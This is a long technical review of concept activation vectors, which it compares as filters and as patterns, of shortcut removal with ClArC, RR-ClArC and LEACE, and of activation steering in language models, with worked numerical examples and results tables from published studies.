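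Rectifiers cause disagreement between layers even when patterns are used. Raising a feature from −3 to −1 has no effect after the rectifier, but raising it from 1 to 3 adds 2. A single vector in the next layer can describe only the average of such changes. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different layers represent different components of a concept, and they recommend testing several layers.

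### Entangled concepts and positions

Nicolson and colleagues showed how correlated concepts affect TCAV by training one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" also had a high score. The second network recognised the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it probably did not rely on colour.

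A CAV can also represent the absence of other concepts. The CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarities, since each shape can have only one colour. A positive score for "red" could therefore partly mean that the class score rises when blue or green disappears. A difference of means has the same problem, because the examples without red contain more of the other colours.

The choice of negative examples affected the accuracy of concept classifiers in a test on skin images. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma (AUC 0.91) and computed CAVs for clinical signs such as irregular streaks. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for these signs were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60 to 75%. Classifiers for possible shortcuts, such as rulers and dark corners, were 80 to 90%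 accurate. A TCAV score for a clinical sign is hard to interpret when the classifier for that sign has such low accuracy.

To check a CAV for spatial dependency, Nicolson and colleagues rearrange it into the layer's grid and calculate the length of the vector at each position. When all the red examples were on one side of the image, these lengths were close to zero on the other side. The gradient on that other side therefore has almost no influence on the TCAV score, however the network uses that region.

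One can use this property deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from the baseline. This showed that the network took position into account, as the class required.

### One vector for all layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the contradictions between layers by combining the CAVs of all layers into a global concept activation vector. Their method has four steps:

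1. Train an autoencoder for each layer to compress its CAVs to a common length.
2. Train another network to bring the compressed CAVs of the same concept closer together across layers, and to separate them from CAVs for random images.
3. Merge the results into one vector, using an attention mechanism to weight the layers.
4. Convert this vector back into a CAV for each layer with the autoencoders, and run TCAV as usual.

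The tests covered three image networks, with 50 images per concept. In GoogleNet, the TCAV scores of "dotted" for the class "zebra" had a standard deviation of 0.218 across layers with ordinary CAVs and 0.019 with the global vector. But the training in step 3 penalises the variance of TCAV scores across layers, so the lower variance mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

The more stable scores were not always more plausible. He and colleagues consider "zigzagged" irrelevant to zebras, but in MobileNetV2 its mean score with the global vector was 0.628, higher than the 0.600 for "striped". In ResNet50V2, both concepts had a mean score of 0.597.

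The global vector was harder to manipulate. He and colleagues altered the "dotted" images so that their activations in one layer resembled those of striped images. In that layer, the score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with the ordinary CAV, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the global vector.

The method starts from the weights of linear classifiers, so if the weights have the same error in every layer, merging them into a global vector can preserve that error. Merging could also hide real differences between layers. Comparing the global vector with paired displacements, as in the tests of pattern-CAVs, would show whether greater agreement between layers also brings the vector closer to the concept direction.

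## Removing a network's reliance on an unwanted concept

If a sensitivity test indicates that a network treats band-aids as a sign of harmlessness, an analyst can use the same CAV to correct the network. The analyst can remove the component along the CAV from every activation, or fine-tune the network (train it a little further) with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV. Both methods work only to the extent that the CAV matches the direction in which a band-aid moves the activations.

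### Projecting activations and penalising gradients

Anders, Weber and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which appeared in a journal in 2022. ClArC uses CAVs to represent artifacts, such as band-aids, that accompany a class by accident, and to stop a network from relying on them. Its projective version leaves the network's weights alone and edits each activation at one layer. For a CAV v of length 1, the edited activation is

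a′ = a − v(v·(a − m))

where m is the mean activation of images without the artifact. All edited activations have the same component along v, so the later layers receive no information from that component.

In the invented two-feature layer, one photograph had the activation (5, 3) without a band-aid and (8, 3) with one. With v = (1, 0) and m = (3, 2), the projection maps both to (3, 3). The later layers then receive the same input whether or not the photograph shows a band-aid, but they also lose the first feature's information about brightness.

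Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues proposed the penalty in *From Hope to Safety* (2023) and called the method Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). During fine-tuning, the network minimises

L = L_task + λ(g·v)²

L_task is the ordinary training loss, g is the gradient of the network's output at the activation a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product g·v is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. Squaring it penalises the network whether the concept raises or lowers the output.

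The two methods are closely related. If the later layers are linear with gradient g, projecting the activations has the same effect as replacing g with g − v(g·v), which is perpendicular to v. A strong penalty also makes the gradient perpendicular to v, but training can adjust the remaining weights at the same time to recover some of the lost accuracy.

The penalty controls only the effect of small changes to an activation. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 for a photograph without a band-aid and 2 for the same photograph with one. At −1, a rectifier's output and gradient are both zero, so the penalty has no effect, even though adding the band-aid raises the output to 2. Fine-tuning on images with and without the artifact reduces this problem.

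### What remains after projecting out a filter

In the example of two overlapping clouds, the concept changed only the first feature, while the best filter was (1, 2). The covariance of the features with the label was (1.5, 0). Projecting out the filter changes this covariance to

(1.5, 0) − (1, 2) × 1.5/5 = (1.2, −0.6)

The concept is still easy to detect after the projection. All activations now lie on a line along (2, −1), and a threshold on 2x₁ − x₂ misclassifies only about 10% of the examples, compared with 6.9% for the first feature alone before the projection. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves a covariance of (0, 0), and only the second feature remains, which contains no information about the label.

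The penalty fails in the same way. A network with the gradient (2, −1) satisfies it, because its sensitivity to the filter is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. But adding the concept moves the activation by (3, 0) and raises the output by 6. If the penalty uses the pattern instead, the gradient must be a multiple of (0, 1) to satisfy it, and the concept no longer affects the output.

After a projection, the part of the concept's displacement perpendicular to the CAV remains. Its length is √(1 − c²) times the original, where c is the cosine similarity between the CAV and the concept direction. For the filter (1, 2), c is 0.45 and 89% of the length remains. A CAV with a cosine similarity of 0.9 still leaves 44%, and reducing this to 10% requires a similarity of 0.995. A pattern that only approximates the concept direction can therefore leave a considerable part of the concept in the activations.

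### Correcting networks with known shortcuts

Pahde and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on networks they had deliberately trained with a shortcut, either a timestamp on some melanoma images or increased brightness in X-rays from one age group. They measured accuracy on a clean test set and on a biased one with the artifact in every image. For convolutional networks, they also used LRP to calculate how much of the prediction's relevance fell on the timestamp.

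The table shows the results for VGG16 and the timestamp.

| CAV used for the correction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, biased | Relevance on the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Lasso weights | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ridge weights | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| SVM weights | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression weights | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Pattern | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

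A network that ignored the timestamp would be about equally accurate on both test sets. Using the pattern narrowed the accuracy gap between them from 54 percentage points to 11 and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. The best filter left a gap of 45 points.

The advantage of patterns is largest for VGG16. The next table gives accuracy on biased images for all four networks in the published comparison. "Best filter" is the highest of the four filter results, which slightly favours filters because nobody could know in advance which would be highest.

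| Network | Timestamp: none | Best filter | Pattern | Brightness: none | Best filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Outside VGG16, the pattern beat the best filter by at most 5 points, and logistic regression did slightly better than the pattern on brightness in the Vision Transformer. In VGG16, correcting for brightness with the SVM filter reduced clean accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69, while correcting with the pattern left it unchanged.

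Correcting a network along the wrong direction can increase its reliance on a shortcut. In the Vision Transformer, fine-tuning with the SVM weights for the timestamp lowered accuracy on biased images from 0.67 to 0.61. It also raised the share of relevance on the timestamp, which Pahde and colleagues measured with SHAP for this network, from 0.15 to 0.22.

As a further check, they calculated TCAV scores along the paired reference directions after the correction. For brightness in VGG16, the score's distance from 0.5 fell from 0.29 to 0.14 with the pattern and to 0.24 with the SVM. For the timestamp, the distance after correction was 0.07 with logistic regression and 0.10 with the pattern, even though the pattern did much better on biased images. TCAV scores depend only on the sign of each sensitivity, so they may not reflect a large reduction in its size.

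### Costs, exceptions and real artifacts

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Pahde and colleagues report that using the pattern to correct ResNet18 for the timestamp raised accuracy on biased images from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common timestamps are. If a fraction q of the photographs has one, the correction gains 0.19q and loses 0.08(1 − q), so overall accuracy improves only if q is above about 30%. For VGG16, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 5%. A hospital may also care more about some mistakes than others, which overall accuracy does not capture.

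When the unwanted concept was brightness, logistic regression raised ResNet18's accuracy on biased images from 0.48 to 0.74, while the pattern raised it only to 0.67. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the artifact's direction. Bright X-rays all came from one age group, so a pattern computed across all groups would contain signs of age, and penalising it would also reduce the network's use of those signs.

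The strength of the penalty and the choice of layer also matter. In the 2024 version, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 passes through the data at a tenth of the original learning rate, and used validation images to choose λ from values between 10⁵ and 5 × 10⁹. For the timestamp in VGG16, they chose 10⁷ for every type of CAV. When they repeated the correction at each convolutional layer of VGG16, they found that in the layers near the output, the pattern consistently did better than the filters.

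The results for EfficientNet-B0 changed between the two versions. In 2024, the SVM raised accuracy on brightened X-rays from 0.46 to only 0.50, while the pattern raised it to 0.61. In the published version, both reached 0.75. The 2024 experiments applied the correction after the last convolutional layer, while the published ones applied it after one of the last three, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing CAVs at a single layer can therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of filters.

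Pahde and colleagues tested the correction for real band-aids on clean test images with band-aids pasted in. In VGG16, correcting with the pattern raised accuracy on these images from 0.75 to 0.79, while correcting with the SVM raised it to 0.78. The share of relevance on the band-aid fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the pattern and to 0.46 with the SVM. In the other three networks, no correction changed accuracy on these images by more than 0.01.

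Band-aids had only a small effect on those networks to begin with. ResNet50, for example, scored 0.87 on clean images and 0.82 on images with a pasted band-aid. Some of this gap may come from the pasting itself, since a band-aid can cover part of the lesion. Pahde and colleagues also warn that their automatic outlines of the artifacts contain errors.

The 2024 version repeats the VGG16 test for two other real artifacts. For rulers, accuracy on biased images rose from 0.72 to 0.79 with the pattern, 0.77 with lasso or ridge weights, and 0.74 with the SVM. For ink marks on the skin, accuracy stayed at 0.75 with every CAV.

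### Removing along the pattern what the filter reads

Projecting out a pattern removes the covariance with the label, but it can also remove a lot of unrelated variation. LEACE, published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, makes a concept undetectable to linear classifiers while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single concept, it combines the filter and the pattern.

Let m now be the mean of all activations, and let c = Cov(a, t) be the covariance of the features with the label. A linear erasure subtracts from each feature j some weighted sum of the centred features, dⱼ·(a − m). The best weights dⱼ follow in four steps:

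1. After the subtraction, the covariance of feature j with the label is cⱼ − dⱼ·c. To erase the concept, this has to be zero, so dⱼ·c = cⱼ.
2. The average squared change to feature j is the variance of the subtracted amount, dⱼ·(Σₓdⱼ). We want the smallest variance that still satisfies step 1.
3. LDA solves the same kind of problem when it fixes the gap between two classes and minimises the variance of the score. The solution is a multiple of Σₓ⁻¹c, which is the least-squares filter w. Step 1 then gives dⱼ = (cⱼ/(w·c))w.
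4. All features therefore use the same score, w·(a − m), and differ only in the factor cⱼ/(w·c). Collecting these factors in a vector p gives

a′ = a − p(w·(a − m)), with p = c/(w·c)

Because c = Σₓw, the vector p is the pattern of the filter w. The filter measures how much of the concept an activation appears to contain, and the erasure removes that amount along p. This is an oblique projection because p is generally not perpendicular to the set of activations that the erasure leaves unchanged.

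The table compares the three projections for the two clouds, whose overall mean is zero.

| Projection | Edited activation | Average squared change | Covariance with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the filter | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | 0.53 | (1.2, −0.6) |
| Along the pattern | (0, x₂) | 3.27 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | 2.67 | (0, 0) |

The filter changes the activations least but does not erase the concept. LEACE replaces the first feature with −2x₂, the best linear estimate of the first feature's noise given the second feature. A later layer that uses the first feature for another purpose therefore still receives part of the information it uses.

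In the band-aid example, LEACE turns both (5, 3) and (8, 3) into (5.5, 3), and the darker photographs' activations, (1, 1) and (4, 1), into (3.5, 1). This removes the band-aid's effect. Brightness still raises both features, whereas the ordinary projection along the pattern gave every photograph the same first feature.

The derivation also shows that when a linear erasure of a single concept uses one score to set how much to remove, it must subtract a multiple of the pattern. If the erasure subtracts u(v·(a − m)), the remaining covariance with the concept is c − u(v·c). This is zero only if u points along c, so any other direction leaves the concept in place. The vector v, which computes the score, can be any vector whose dot product with c is not zero, though a poor choice makes the edit larger than necessary.

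LEACE needs a good estimate of the filter w, which is hard to get when a layer has more features than examples. An error in the estimated pattern is more serious than an error in w, because new activations will then still covary with the label after the edit.

### Only linear information disappears

If a binary label has zero covariance with the activations, the two groups have the same mean activation, so any linear score has the same mean in both groups. For squared error, the SVM's loss and the logistic loss, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's mean score. A constant prediction therefore does at least as well on these losses as any linear classifier.

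Some thresholds can still perform better than chance. In the earlier tilt example, the feature was 0 for upright objects and −2 or +2 for tilted ones. If the upright and tilted groups are equally large, a classifier that calls an object tilted when the feature exceeds 1 is right for 75% of the objects.

A non-linear layer can recover much more. In the earlier example, striped animals had activations near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others had activations near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). LEACE would change nothing because the two groups already have equal means. But if the next layer has two rectified neurons, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), their outputs sum to about 2 for striped animals and about 0 for the others, so a linear classifier on that layer can separate the groups.

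Fel and colleagues observed this in DINOv2, a large image network. They used LEACE at the ninth block to remove the difference between land and water backgrounds. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUC of 0.44, and a newly fitted linear classifier reached only 0.59. A non-linear classifier still exceeded 0.98, because the activations for the two backgrounds had the same mean but different covariance matrices. Linear classifiers could detect the background again within two layers.

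### Birds on the wrong background

The background experiments use Waterbirds, a set of images that combine pictures of birds with separate landscape photographs. The network has to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, but it can use the background as a shortcut. To make the problem as hard as possible, Fel and colleagues placed all 2,066 training birds on the background that matched their class, so the background predicted the training labels as well as the bird did.

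The test images show 256 other birds on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues report the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training of the whole network reached 51.6%.

The estimate of the background direction is the difference between the mean activations for 64 additional birds on one background and for the same birds on the other. Because each bird appears on both backgrounds, the direction does not include the bird's class, so a penalty on it does not also penalise recognising birds.

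Fel and colleagues then trained the network with several penalties on its response to this direction. One was the squared product of gradient and direction, as in RR-ClArC. Another, Shuffle, swaps the activation's component along the direction with that of another image and penalises the resulting change in output, so it also covers changes too large for a gradient to describe. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties at the last layer. It was between 85.9% and 93.8% with them at the ninth block, where Shuffle scored highest.

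The difference of means worked better for these penalties than the classifier weights that Fel and colleagues tested. This agrees with the results for RR-ClArC in most of Pahde's networks. The comparison also used matched pairs, which favour the difference of means but are rarely available for naturally occurring concepts.

Even an accurate direction can become outdated during training. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, the network learned to represent the background along a different one, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore normally recalculated the difference of means every 100 training steps. In a test of different intervals, recalculating it every 50 steps was often enough to track the change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. When the layers below the penalty were frozen, the background direction could not change, and projecting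 it out worked almost as well as training on balanced data.

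## Class means and probe weights in language models

Researchers often steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. Unlike fine-tuning against a concept, this leaves the weights unchanged. The vector usually comes from class means or from a probe, so researchers face the same choice between patterns and filters, though mostly under other names.

### Steering and detection

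The simplest kind of steering replaces each activation a at one layer with

a′ = a + αv

where the number α sets the strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls v the steering direction and α the steering factor, and keeps "steering vector" for the whole intervention. Many other papers call v itself the steering vector.

If a vector v is added to a model's activations to make it write more politely, v should be the change that politeness makes to those activations, so that the later layers receive activations like those of polite text. Detecting politeness requires a filter, whose score responds to politeness and to as little else as possible.

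In the example of the two clouds, the concept moves the activations by (3, 0), and the best filter is (1, 2). This displacement raises the filter's score by 3, and so does adding (0.6, 1.2), a multiple of the filter. But (0.6, 1.2) moves the first feature only a fifth of the way from one class mean to the other. It also moves the second feature, which the concept does not change, by about three standard deviations. In general, if a multiple of the filter raises the score as much as the concept does, it moves the activations a fraction c² of the way along the concept's displacement, where c is the cosine similarity between the filter and the displacement.

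The effect on the output depends on the gradient of the later layers with respect to the activation. If the gradient is (1, 2), like the filter, both changes raise the output by 3. If it is (1, 0), so that only the first feature affects the output, the true displacement raises the output by 3 and the filter raises it by 0.6.

Adding a fixed vector is only one form of steering. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) also describes forms in which the added vector is a linear function of the activation or the output of a small network. The choice of estimator, the method used to compute v, is separate from the choice of form. Fel and colleagues credit this separation to a 2026 essay by Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, on the question of why one should steer by difference of means. If steering with probe weights fails, the problem may be the estimator,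 and adding a fixed vector computed another way may still work.

### Mass-mean probing

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered language models towards truthful answers by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. They compared probe weights with the "mass mean shift", the vector from the mean activation of false examples to that of true ones. They noted that the two can point in different directions when the activations in each class vary more along some axes than others. Their results led them to suggest that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that makes a model's text truthful.

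Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, turned the mean shift into a probe. They worked with LLaMA-2 models and simple true or false statements, for example about which country a city is in. Their direction θ is the difference of means between the true and the false statements. To classify new statements from the same source, they centre the activations and use the score

θ·(Σ⁻¹a) = (Σ⁻¹θ)·a

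where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Mass-mean probing therefore keeps two vectors. The direction θ is the pattern of the label, and Σ⁻¹θ is the LDA filter.

Marks and Tegmark, like Haufe and colleagues, object to reading a direction off a classifier's weights, because the weights also adjust to cancel variation unrelated to the label. They also prove that with unlimited data and equal covariance matrices in both classes, logistic regression converges to the direction Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the shared covariance matrix and θ is the difference between the class means.

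For statements from a different dataset, the probe uses θ alone, without Σ⁻¹, because the original dataset's covariance may not describe the new data. On new datasets, θ was about as accurate as logistic regression in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Later work does not always distinguish the two kinds of vector. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups the SVM with mass-mean probing as "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression with neural-network classifiers as "statistics-based". It describes the truth direction as the vector perpendicular to the separating hyperplane. Under that description, the truth direction is a filter, so the SVM belongs with logistic regression.

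### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested which vector changes a model's answers. They first swapped activations between prompts to find where the truth of a statement matters, and chose a group of layers at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it. Their test prompts give two labelled examples about the meaning of Spanish words, then a third statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added each vector to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones.

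The effect is given as a share of the original gap between true and false statements. A value of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and 1 means it labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as true ones, or the reverse. Each cell below gives the result for logistic regression, then for the difference of means.

| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
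|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

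In the 13B model, the difference of means was far more effective than logistic regression in every comparison, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap was smaller, and logistic regression did better in three of the five tests that turned true statements into false ones.

Some of the difference may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moves the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. The same scaling turned the filter (1, 2) into (0.6, 1.2), which covers little of the concept's displacement. A longer vector along the probe weights might have had more effect in the 13B model. Where both vectors work about equally well at this scaling, it may be because the later layers use the activations much as the probe does.

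The last row of the table comes from text without factual content that ends in a likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained on this text were poor at separating true from false statements in several other datasets, yet its difference of means had a large effect in the 13B model. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, which may explain part of the effect, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. A vector can evidently change a model's answers about truth without being a good estimate of a truth direction.

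*MURANO* (2026), a software package for such experiments, repeated the test with vectors from cities and their negations. The difference of means scored 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. Probe accuracy was harder to reproduce and differed by up to 10.5 percentage points.

### AxBench and later comparisons

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, rather than on truth alone, for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma-2 and two in the 9-billion-parameter version. For each concept, the training data had 72 responses that express it and 72 that do not.

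Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUC. To measure steering, they added a vector while the model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers it. The vectors from means and probes all had length 1, and Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions before scoring the other half. Poor scaling therefore cannot explain a poor result, although it might in the tests on truth.

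The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, component chosen by AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe weights detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well and was ahead at all four layers. This is the clearest evidence from language models that how well a vector detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers.

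On average, the filter had no advantage in detection, although in principle it should have one. It was clearly ahead only at the later layer of the 9B model, with an AUC of 0.942 against 0.921. The labels may partly explain why it did not do better. Wu and colleagues gave every token the label of its whole response, so many tokens count as examples of a concept unrelated to them. In tests by Pahde and colleagues, false labels harmed filters more than patterns.

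The training data could also distort the difference of means, because the two groups of responses differ in source as well as in concept. GPT-4o mini generated the responses that express a concept, and the Gemma model generated the others.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make the model more likely to produce responses that express it. ReFT-r1 beat both estimators at steering, so the difference of means is not the best vector for steering, even if it is the better estimate of how activations change. Training a vector only to make those responses more likely did not work, scoring only 0.026. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every kind of steering.

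Wu and colleagues blame the poor results of sparse autoencoders partly on the automatic descriptions of their components. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) follows up on this using two layers of the 9B model and labels from Stack Exchange forums, and reports that sparse autoencoders can then outperform simple baselines, though prompting still does better.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines when steering succeeds. It projects activations onto the difference of means and divides the gap between the two groups by the spread within them. Across 36 datasets, a larger ratio was associated with stronger steering and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. For the two clouds, this ratio is 3.0 along the difference of means and 4.6 along the filter. The higher value would be a misleading guide to steering, because the filter cancels noise that remains in the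 activation when one adds a vector to it.

Probe-based directions sometimes steer a model as intended. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) repeatedly fitted linear classifiers and projected out their weights, which gave 14 domain-specific truth directions and one general direction. Intervening along the domain-specific directions shifted the model's log-probability difference towards the truth by 0.05 on average. The general direction steered the wrong way, with an average effect of −0.07, although the paper suggests such directions may be good enough for monitoring. All 15 directions came from classifiers, so the experiment does not test whether a difference of means would have transferred better.

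Where one adds the vector also matters. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) chose attention heads by their causal effect on a model's responses. On three tasks and three models, this worked better than choosing them with probes.

None of these steering results can by itself establish that a vector is the concept direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different vectors can produce the same behaviour, and reports this for several models, traits and extraction methods. In the example of the two clouds, if the later layers have the gradient (1, 2), the displacements (3, 0) and (0.6, 1.2) give the same output. Only the activations show that the concept causes the first displacement.

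### Encoders and decoders

In a sparse autoencoder, the rows of the encoder matrix act as filters and the columns of the decoder matrix as patterns. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the strength of component j as max(0, eⱼ·a + bⱼ), where eⱼ is the component's encoder row and bⱼ a constant, and training keeps most strengths at zero. The decoder columns come from minimising the reconstruction error of all components together, not from Haufe's formula. AxBench detects with the rows and steers with the columns, so it does not measure the effect of swapping them. The nearest evidence, in the table above, is that choosing the component with the best AUC on the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the score for steering with that component's column, from 0.165 to 0.157.

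Researchers also combine autoencoders with class means. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) calculates the difference between the mean component strengths for one language and for all others, and describes the resulting directions as easier to control than ordinary differences of means. The decoder is linear apart from a constant term, so decoding this difference gives the difference between the mean reconstructed activations. If the autoencoder reconstructed activations perfectly, this would equal the ordinary difference of means. Any advantage must therefore come from reconstruction error or from components that the analyst leaves out.

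*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each activation from one dataset with a similar activation from a second dataset, subtracts one from the other, and trains an autoencoder on the differences. Each decoder column is then a candidate steering direction, interpreted by steering the model with it.

### The causal inner product

At the last layer of a language model, the vectors that read a concept are part of the model itself. Each token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector u(y), and the probability of y as the next token is proportional to exp(a·u(y)), where a is the final activation. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

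a·(u(queen) − u(king))

The difference between the two unembedding vectors acts as a filter for gender, which Park and colleagues call an unembedding representation of the concept. Their embedding representation is the direction in which the activation a has to move to change the concept, so it is the vector to use for steering.

To get from one to the other, they use the covariance matrix Σᵤ of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) both restate the construction. The causal inner product of two unembedding vectors u and u′ is

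u·(Σᵤ⁻¹u′)

and multiplying a concept's reading vector by Σᵤ⁻¹ gives its writing vector. The aim is for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to have a causal inner product of zero. The writing vector of one then has no effect on the reading of the other.

Take an invented vocabulary of four words, with two features:

| Word | Unembedding vector | Change in score after adding (1, 0) | Change in score after adding (1, −1) |
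|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| queen | (0, −1) | 0 | +1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

In both languages, going from the male to the female word adds (2, 0), so the reading vector for gender points along (1, 0). Adding it to the activation favours the female words, but it also favours French over English. The covariance matrix of the four vectors is

Σᵤ = [2, 1; 1, 1], with the inverse Σᵤ⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 2]

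Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (1, −1). Adding this vector raises both female words by 1, lowers both male words by 1, and leaves the balance between the languages unchanged.

Haufe's transformation also uses a covariance matrix to turn a reading vector into another vector, but it multiplies by the covariance of the activations, which depends on the texts run through the model. Park and colleagues multiply by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, which depends only on the model's fixed weights, as *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

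The two methods can give different results. If the activations in a dataset vary equally in all directions, Haufe's pattern for the filter (1, 0) is also (1, 0). This pattern correctly describes that dataset, in which the scores for gender and language are correlated, but using it as a steering vector would change the language too. The methods agree if one applies Haufe's theorem to the gender and language filters together. Because there are then as many filters as features, the pattern for gender points along (1, −1) whatever the covariance of the activations.

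*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same relation as a change of coordinates. It transforms unembedding vectors by a matrix A and activations by A⁻ᵀ, which leaves every dot product between them unchanged. Filters and patterns change by the same rules when an analyst rescales or rotates a layer. With A = Σᵤ^(−1/2), the reading and writing vectors of a concept point in the same direction in the new coordinates. For Haufe's formula to also give a pattern that points along its filter, the activations would need equal variance in every direction in these coordinates, which the construction does not guarantee.

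Park and colleagues' construction needs no labelled activations, but it applies only at the end of the network, where activations are multiplied by the unembedding vectors, and only to concepts that pairs of words can express. Haufe's formula applies at any layer, given a filter and a set of activations from which to compute the filter's pattern.
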